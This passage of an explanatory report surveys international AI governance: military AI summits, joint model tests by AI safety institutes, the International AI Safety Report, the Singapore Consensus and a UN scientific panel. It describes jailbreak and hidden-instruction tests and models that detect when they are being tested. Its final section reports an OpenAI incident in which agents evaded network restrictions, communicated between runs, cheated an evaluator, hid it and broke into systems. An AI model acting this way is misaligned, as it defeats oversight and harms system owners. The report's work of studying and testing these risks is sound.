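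In Seoul, 96 countries attended and 61 endorsed the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). China objected mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* explains. Two months later, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control those decisions, so China's refusal in Seoul did not mean that it rejected the idea. It may have disliked the wording, or it may have preferred to make the concession directly to the United States, from which it could expect something in return.

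The American position changed more thoroughly. The United States had helped lead the first two summits and had launched its own declaration on military AI in The Hague, with working groups to follow it up. That work stopped after the administration changed in 2025. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution could lead to centralised global control over a critical technology.

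At A Coruña, 85 countries attended and 35 signed a joint declaration on military AI that day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. The signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in deciding whether to accept such limits.

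Yasmin Afina, an adviser to the summit, said some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Seoul text was also more concrete than The Hague's, and about as many states endorsed it. Delegates at A Coruña also blamed tension between the United States and Europe. And the organisers had left out the most demanding proposals. A commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for talks, but the text includes neither, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). When the summit closed, nobody had announced a fourth.

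### Statements, institutions and deadlines

Critics of the AI summits say they produce statements without changing conduct. The Bletchley testing agreement is some good evidence for this. Four large developers had agreed to let their models be tested before release, but by late April 2024 three had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The lost thresholds and the eight companies without a published policy also support the criticism.

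Defenders reply that a summit gives governments and companies a date to work towards. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) credited the Bletchley summit with spurring others to act faster. In the days before the summit, the White House ordered certain companies to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and the Frontier Model Forum named its first director. Seven AI companies published their safety policies five days before the summit opened.

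The companies would probably not have published when they did without the summit, since Britain had been pressing them to publish. The case that the summit influenced the White House order is weaker, because American officials had their own reasons for issuing it. Bletchley may have changed the order's date more than its contents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute and Bengio's scientific report are better evidence for the defenders. Both began at Bletchley and survived the change of agenda in Paris, though Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days afterwards. Britain could pay for them and appoint people to run them without waiting for another government. The thresholds needed agreement among 27 countries, and no permanent staff were assigned to draft them. The experts who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test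 ban had a mandate that did not depend on who hosted the next meeting. The AI summits have no such group, so when France took over from South Korea as host, it inherited a deadline it had little interest in enforcing.

The company commitments lie somewhere in between. A company could write its framework on its own, and most did. Summit hosts could not punish those that didn't, but legislators can. By December 2025 METR was comparing the companies' policies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with California's Senate Bill 53, which turns the promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty for the largest developers.

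## The international network of AI safety institutes

While the summits turned towards investment and wider access to AI, a smaller group of governments continued testing models. Britain and the United States had announced the first AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit, so that each government would have its own people to examine the newest models, TIME reported. Other countries set up similar bodies, and in Seoul the American commerce secretary announced an international network of these institutes.

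The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement in Seoul and were possible members, but that the United States announced in September that Kenya would take the last place. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. They brought some work to the launch, including a joint statement on assessing risks and the results of a first shared test, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the American institute.)

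Some institutes had already agreed to work in pairs. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would align their methods, exchange staff and run at least one joint test. Britain made similar agreements with Canada and Singapore later that year. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had let them examine before release. An unreleased model is one of a company's most valuable secrets, and a company will more readily show it to two governments than to ten. By contrast, the network's first two exercises used models that anyone could download.

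### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B model. Because this was a trial of the process, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes used familiar public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions). Their experts met every week and recorded the choices they made.

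One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. The Americans scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. All three had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. They shared their code and the model's answers, and found that the gap came from the settings for the maximum length of an answer and for how the grading program picked the final number out of the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

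Suppose a model solves 96 problems out of 100. If the length limit cuts off two of those answers before the model gives the result, and the grading program can't read four others because they end in "42 apples" instead of "42", the score is 90. The British and American institutes reported margins of error of about half a point. Those margins cover only chance variation, such as which questions happen to be in the set, so they did not reflect a grading problem worth more than six points.

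The second disagreement was over SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, to see whether the model invents one. The American score was 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The difference was not due to an error. The Americans had spent extra time on their prompt, with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions.

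The scoring rule, called F1, helps to explain why instructions matter so much. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "Lake Geneva" and the model writes "near Lake Geneva in Switzerland", the answer's recall is 1 but its precision is 2/5, so its F1 is about 0.57. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible could raise the F1 to 1 without making the model better at reading. The American score is probably a better guide to what a skilled user can get out of the model, and the British score to what a casual user will see. A government that set a legal minimum score of 80 would have to specify which prompt to use.

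The institutes dealt with this by reporting a range of scores from different prompts, and they discussed registering their methods before testing. For the cybersecurity part of the next exercise, they agreed on the prompts at the start and used one testing program, Inspect, which the British institute had built. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review.

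### Ten languages

In the first exercise, the Americans had also tested Llama in fourteen languages, using worked examples in English, and found it much weaker in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, focused on language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages on requests involving privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, and on attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions.

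The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Another AI model marked the answers, and native speakers then marked them again. Kenya, for example, handled the Kiswahili answers, and Canada handled those in Cantonese and Telugu.

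On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and sometimes much weaker. In Japan's run, tricks for bypassing one model's safeguards worked 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese.

The scores also depended on whether a person or an AI marked the answers. Japan's reviewers checked 400 of one model's answers in Japanese and found 81 unacceptable. The AI marker rejected 41 of those and passed the other 40, and it rejected nothing that the reviewers had accepted. The same 400 answers scored about 90% with the AI marker and 80% with the reviewers. The AI marker's most common mistake was to pass an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The real gap may be larger, since the reviewers could see the AI marker's verdicts, which may have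 swayed them towards agreeing.

Reviewers also disagreed with one another. South Korea's four reviewers often differed, and sometimes one changed their mind on a second reading. An English and a French reviewer reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because only the French one thought the details were enough to act on. Canada's team translated prompts for a Hong Kong audience but judged the answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright since 2016, so a prompt meant to test for piracy no longer did. A translator had turned "forge" into a Malay word that simply means "copy".

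These problems are harder to fix than a length limit. Two countries can agree on a grading program in a week, but they may disagree about what is private, illegal or rude.

### Agents and broken puzzles

The third exercise, published in July 2025 when the network met in Vancouver, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the testers used its version of one of the benchmarks. Applying lessons from the previous round, the institutes used two AI markers and recorded their verdicts on a separate sheet from the one the human reviewers filled in.

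*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the first, which tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to somebody else. The two agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of cases, far less often than the chatbots in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

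Agents sometimes got a safe result only because they were incompetent. In Farsi, agents that had agreed to a harmful task often failed to finish it because they couldn't use the translated tools. Canada's reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

Britain led the second strand, on hacking. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's team ran two models through 119 puzzles, ten times each, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the records. Each team changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, clearly lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop made almost no difference.

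The number of attempts a model gets, and how a laboratory scores them, can greatly change the result. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. A laboratory that averages ten attempts will report about 30%, while one that asks whether the model succeeds at least once will report a chance of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The average is more useful to a customer who needs reliability, while the second figure better reflects the chances of a hacker who can try all day and needs to get in only once.

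Some of the puzzles were broken. The instructions for one said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. Another needed a file from the internet, which the agents couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues advise testers to check that every puzzle can be solved, and to consider excluding results from any that can't. Otherwise a faulty test may lead a government to conclude that a model is harmless.

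Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, praised the institutes for "taking joint action" and doing more than exchange notes, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The exercises support her view, since the cause of Singapore's low maths score was in the code and the raw answers and would have been very hard to identify from a published report.

### Dropping the word "safety"

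Governments were meanwhile changing their institutes' purposes. In February 2025, Britain's renamed AI Security Institute began to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. In June, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new task was to develop guidelines for making AI systems secure and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A year later, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, whose goals now include innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

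The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. A draft document called this a "re-focus", according to Hersey and Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also fitted the US government's priorities better. CAISI, which had sat out the third exercise, hosted the San Diego meeting.

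The new name fits what the members had been doing, since all three exercises were mainly about how to measure. But a network devoted to measurement can choose to measure things that have little to do with danger, and its 2026 output tends toward such things.

In February the members published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The points include deciding what a test is for before running it and reporting how uncertain the results are. The members did not agree on how much of a test to make public. In July they met in Seoul and issued their first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is for independent testers who use existing benchmarks.

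The guidance settles part of the argument from 2024. Testers who compare models should always mark answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose, because a tester may need a different prompt for each model to find out the best it can do. Testers should also compare a machine's marks with human ones on a sample of answers, which would have caught the lenient marking in Japanese.

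The guidance does not, however, cover how to test whether safeguards hold under attack, how often a model misbehaves, or whether a model makes people better at a task than an internet search would. Governments would need these tests for the thresholds they promised in Seoul in 2024. The network says that later guidance may cover them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as the next priority.

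### China's counterparts

China has never been a member of the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called its absence notable because it had attended the Bletchley summit. The network grew out of a statement that a smaller group of governments signed in Seoul, where China signed nothing.

Until 2025 it was also unclear which Chinese body the network would have invited. That February, around the Paris summit, several Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The association mostly represents Chinese experts in dealings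 with other countries, while its members do the testing. The Shanghai laboratory has also published its own framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Separately, China's internet regulator requires companies to test and register public chatbots, and the tests cover political content as well as safety.

China has had limited contact with the network's members. Chinese officials and experts have met them at summits, and China nominated an expert to advise on the international scientific report, whose secretariat is based at the British institute. No Chinese body is listed as a participant in any of the three joint exercises. Australia's team reviewed the Mandarin answers, and Canada's team reviewed the Cantonese ones.

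### Membership or one shared test

The case against admitting China rests largely on what like-minded members can do together. They have shared their code and records and let one another find their mistakes, which is awkward even among allies, and their next subjects are more sensitive. In a paper for the 2026 Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but for withholding test questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Ten allies and partners can plausibly share such questions in private. If China joined, most members would probably withhold them, partly for fear of revealing secrets, and the network's joint work would be limited to what everyone could publish.

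The United States would also object. NIST says that CAISI takes part in the network partly to "counter authoritarian influence". In September 2025 CAISI published a critical assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without China's help because anyone can download them. If the United States withdrew, the network would lose the country with the most advanced AI companies.

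The exercises themselves support the case for some contact. Three friendly institutes tested the same model on the same questions, got results more than six points apart, and needed weeks of shared work to find out why. If the United States and China ever agree to limit what a model may do, each will test the other's compliance, and a gap of that size will look like cheating. American seismologists risked wrongly concluding that Soviet nuclear tests broke agreed limits until the two governments compared their measurement methods on real nuclear explosions in 1988.

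Chinese testers would also have knowledge that the members lack, such as how to write Mandarin prompts that don't read like translations. Members have a direct interest in finding out where safeguards fail in a language with over a billion speakers.

Full membership for China would put at risk the work that depends on trust, but a single shared test would not. The 2024 exercise could serve as a template because it used a downloadable model and a public maths benchmark, so neither side would have to share secrets. Singapore, which has led or helped to lead all three exercises, could run the test, much as a Dutch laboratory tested Soviet vaccine for the World Health Organization. Each side would publish its code and answers, and the two would then explain any difference in their scores. The test would show whether American and Chinese testers can get the same score from the same model, which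 nobody yet knows. It would reveal nothing about how dangerous either country's best models are.

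## Governments asking scientists what they agree on

American and Chinese scientists have worked on the same two documents about AI safety, though their governments' testers have not compared scores. The first, the International AI Safety Report, summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second, the Singapore Consensus, lists the research that scientists consider most urgent for making AI safer. It came out of two conferences that Singapore's government held in April 2025 and May 2026.

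### Who decides the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for Bengio's first report. The chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit could nominate one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The report must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

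If panel members object to a passage, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, the chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments have much more control over the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested something in between for a UN report on AI. To win political support, it would let an advisory council amend the text by a two-thirds vote.

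Under the British rules, a government that wants a sentence removed from Bengio's report has to persuade Bengio, and if it can't, it gets a footnote. Suppose one government objects to a draft sentence saying that current safeguards would not stop a determined user from getting help with a biological weapon. If all 32 governments and organisations that nominated panel members for the 2026 edition had to approve every line, the objector could hold up the text until the others softened it. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need 22 votes.

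The British rules produce a blunter report, but no government has to accept any of it. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A government can nominate an expert, welcome the report and then ignore it, which is harder to do if it has approved the text itself.

The panel members include both scientists and officials. In July 2025, according to the UK government, China's member was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the US member was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, said he acted as a conduit to his country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). Members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

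### How the report handles disagreement

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) came out just before the Seoul summit. Its 75 contributors wrote that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". The "Differing views" section is one page long, so most of the disagreement is in the main text. Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

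According to the interim report, experts also often disagreed about a risk because they had different expectations of how society would respond to it. Two scientists can agree on what a model might do in the wrong hands and still disagree about the danger because only one of them trusts governments to act in time, and more research on the model won't settle that disagreement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) showed the spread of opinion more precisely than before, using forecasts and four scenarios for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present pace or speeds up dramatically. It also covered a narrower subject, the risks from the most capable systems, and mostly left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which had been in the 2025 edition.

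### What the 2026 edition found

Contributors largely agreed that AI capabilities were improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing those risks were improving but still insufficient. They differed on how fast capabilities would improve, how severe the risks might become and how well current safeguards would hold up. They agreed much more on the direction of change than on its size, but a government deciding whether to delay a model's release needs some idea of the size.

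The detailed findings are more useful to such a government. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to detect when they were being tested. The writers judged that current systems could not yet escape human control, though they were improving in relevant skills.

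Some of this became outdated quickly. The report said AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It used evidence from before December 2025, and an ability that triples in a year can change a good deal before the next edition. The writers had already published two updates between the annual editions, beginning with Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

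### Washington leaves and Beijing stays

The United States nominated a panel member for the interim report and still had one in July 2025, but it is not on the 2026 list. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear, but the Trump administration had left the World Health Organization the month before, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's content.

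China kept its place on the panel. The previous year, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted Bengio as saying that working with the report's many experts had left him hopeful.

The American withdrawal did less damage to the report than it would have if governments had to approve the text line by line. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. China's government took part, and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers, but no large Chinese AI company is on the list of reviewers. After the withdrawal, the report no longer had an official in Washington whose job included promoting it.

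The report depends heavily on the British government, which still supplies much of the secretariat's staff. Nine people come from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

### Why Singapore could invite both sides

Singapore held its first conference, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit gave safety less prominence. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and head of the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left the false impression "that people don't agree about AI safety". He thought Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

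Singapore had its own reasons for hosting. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore could not outspend the largest AI powers and wanted to attract researchers and companies as a place where people could trust AI. She also worried about relying on foreign systems that Singapore does not control and cannot fully inspect. These are ordinary interests for a small trading state, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much to fear from them. A Chinese laboratory or an American company can send staff to Singapore without appearing to join the other country's project.

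Singapore appears to have carefully balanced Chinese and American involvement in the second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Five of the 14 members of the committee that guided it work at Chinese organisations, four at American ones, three in Singapore and two at Mila. The secretariat's staff came from Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), from Beijing-based Concordia AI, and from the American Future of Life Institute.

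There was no panel of government nominees. The more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, came from many kinds of institution:

- Chinese state-backed institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei
- Western companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft
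- government testing bodies from Britain, Japan and South Korea, and the EU's AI Office

No US government body is on the list. But Singapore included Chinese companies, which Bengio's report does not, while the United States was restricting trade with Huawei.

The weakness of this method is that the host chooses the participants. Most people who fly to a conference on AI safety already think the subject deserves more attention, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Tegmark implied. Bengio's report, by contrast, has to include experts with a wide range of views. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who are well known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe, both worked on its 2026 edition, but neither is among the Singapore contributors.

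### How the organisers drafted the Consensus

The organisers began *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) by combining proposals from Bengio's report with research agendas from the British institute, the American standards agency NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and various academics. The hundred participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the organisers tried to include the topics and terms they suggested. The 2026 edition updated that text in the same way.

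Asking scientists what they agree on is a quick way to find common ground, but it favours adding topics over removing them. Proposing a paragraph on another topic is easier than telling a colleague that a topic is a waste of money.

The two documents share people as well as material. Bengio chairs the report and sat on Singapore's committee with Yao and Zhang. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both. Agreement between the documents therefore shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

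### Four areas of research

The 2026 Consensus divides AI safety research by when a safeguard acts. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm could be, so that developers can decide whether to release a model. Development covers methods for specifying how a system should behave, building it and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures that the other safeguards don't prevent.

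One of the most urgent problems in risk assessment is that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that its test results for Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of how the model would really behave, because its output so often mentioned that it was being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises eight tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, which is less than a third of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make testers more confident in this estimate without making it more accurate.

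On development, the Consensus gives special attention to models that anyone can download, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. One remedy is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers also want ways to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, and tests of whether someone can easily restore that knowledge.

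Control has become harder because companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and they then need a way to check the supervisors. The Consensus recommends research on such checks, and on keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it.

Societal resilience, the new area, was part of control in the 2025 edition, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. The organisers gave it its own section after a year in which AI-enabled cyberattacks and sexual abuse images increased sharply. New models had also raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. If prevention fails that often, it makes sense to study how to repair software faster, report serious incidents and stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses. Much of this work would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped, because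 criminals and dangerous viruses would still be a threat.

### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, drawing on company practice and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The examples below apply them to an imaginary agent that pays a company's bills.

| Principle | What it could mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can pay approved suppliers but cannot add new ones |
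| Traceable identity | The bank can tell which agent sent a payment, and for whom |
| Auditability | It leaves records that an auditor can check later |
| Validated deployment | The company tries it on realistic bills before giving it real money |
| Adversarial resilience | It ignores an instruction hidden in a bill to pay somebody else |
| Multi-agent stability | It does not get into a loop of repeated payments with a supplier's agent |
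| Runtime assurance | Software checks payments as they happen and flags odd ones |
| Interruptibility | Staff can stop it halfway through a batch |
| Legibility | Staff can follow what it is doing and why |
| Human oversight | A person approves unusually large payments |

Some of these are much easier than others. Banks and software companies have been limiting access and keeping records for decades, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that large groups of agents from different companies will behave well together. The companion report treats that as an open research problem. It also warns that no single company can make an agent safe, because the model's developer, the business that uses it and the cloud provider each control only a part.

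### Money, research and law

There is a little evidence that the Consensus has attracted money. In May 2026 Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the research projects it prioritised, but she named no donors or amounts.

Bengio's report is better at recording how little governments spend. The British institute offered at most £4 million in seed grants, of up to £200,000 each, for protecting society against AI failures. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, more than 6,000 times as much. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical work on resilience. Bengio and colleagues don't attribute any of this money to their findings.

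The effect on research is hard to separate from what researchers would have done anyway. If Anthropic studies how to monitor a model's reasoning, it is doing something the Consensus recommends, but Anthropic's own research agenda was one of the sources of the Consensus. Other researchers do use the documents; for example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both. A small example of joint work is the three-month research fellowship that a local group in Singapore, the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), ran from September to December 2026 with mentors from Tsinghua, Fudan and Oxford, according to SASH's announcement, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*. Several of the hub's staff had contributed to the Consensus, though the announcement does not present the fellowship as a result of it.

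Any influence on law would be indirect, because the report is not allowed to recommend laws and the Consensus excludes policy research. Legislators have to work out what either implies. By early 2026 a few jurisdictions were turning voluntary safety practices into legal duties, but that had started for other reasons. In an interview with Transformer before the 2026 edition came out, Yoshua Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than methods for managing its risks, and that it was up to policymakers to act next. He did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit, though he thought such meetings helped countries to coordinate informally. The clearest result so far is more work of the same kind, including a UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs.

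### Whether the agreement costs anyone anything

Sceptics can object that a text acceptable to both Huawei and OpenAI will contain only what neither had a reason to refuse. The Consensus comes close to admitting this when it argues that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". It names urgent research in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but doesn't rank the areas or attach a budget, so a government with money for only two projects would still have to decide which two to fund.

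Some of the Consensus is uncomfortable for China and for American companies. Its contributors include people from Alibaba and Chinese state-backed institutes, but it links downloadable models to many cases of misuse and calls for testing them against deliberate retraining before release. China's vice minister defended the open release of AI models at Bletchley Park, and Alibaba publishes downloadable models. Another of the Consensus's priorities would require American companies to give up some secrecy, because it would let outside authorities know when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

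But these are subjects for research, and a company can support research on how to admit inspectors without committing to admit any. The objection is therefore mostly right about commitments but too harsh about the subjects. An agreed list of subjects can still matter later, as the nuclear experts' partial agreement of 1958 did for the test ban of 1963. Unlike those experts, Bengio's team and Singapore's organisers have already revised their conclusions.

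Bengio's report can also include findings that are unwelcome to the companies it examines, because they can comment on the text but cannot veto it. Its judgement that current risk management is insufficient applies to the companies that reviewed it. The Consensus depends more on its contributors' goodwill, but it also includes claims that are awkward for them. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If so, many of the missing safeguards depend on regulators rather than on more research.

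## The United Nations and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

People from only 13 countries helped to write the Singapore Consensus, and the network of testing institutes has ten members. The UN's trade and development agency estimates that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI, a figure quoted in the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). In the summer of 2025, the United Nations created that panel and a meeting open to all 193 UN members, and China proposed a new organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

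### Forty scientists and a vote

In September 2024, governments promised to create the panel in a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025 with Resolution 79/325, which also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the Global Solutions Initiative, the resolution passed by consensus after months of negotiation.

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution requires gender and regional balance, and co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. The first two co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI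 After Recorded Vote*, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 to the Assembly. The members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each.

The United States had let the resolution pass, but it opposed the appointments in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that it requested a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to an AP report in Newsday. According to the United Nations' record, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone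 had called a vote on such an important matter.

Governments have little control over what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. In return, the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do and must leave out military AI.

### What the panel has published

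The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. It covers seven areas, from farming and health to human rights. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Much of the safety material resembles that in Bengio's other report. For example, both warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The UN report focuses more on countries that buy AI from abroad. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess the most capable models, and those that have it mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Safeguards also tend to be weaker in languages with little written material online, and their designers may not have thought of local crimes. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

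In September the panel published its first brief on a single subject, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It examines an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. During cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers.

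The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and earlier research. It concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It made no recommendations, though it described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar dangers.

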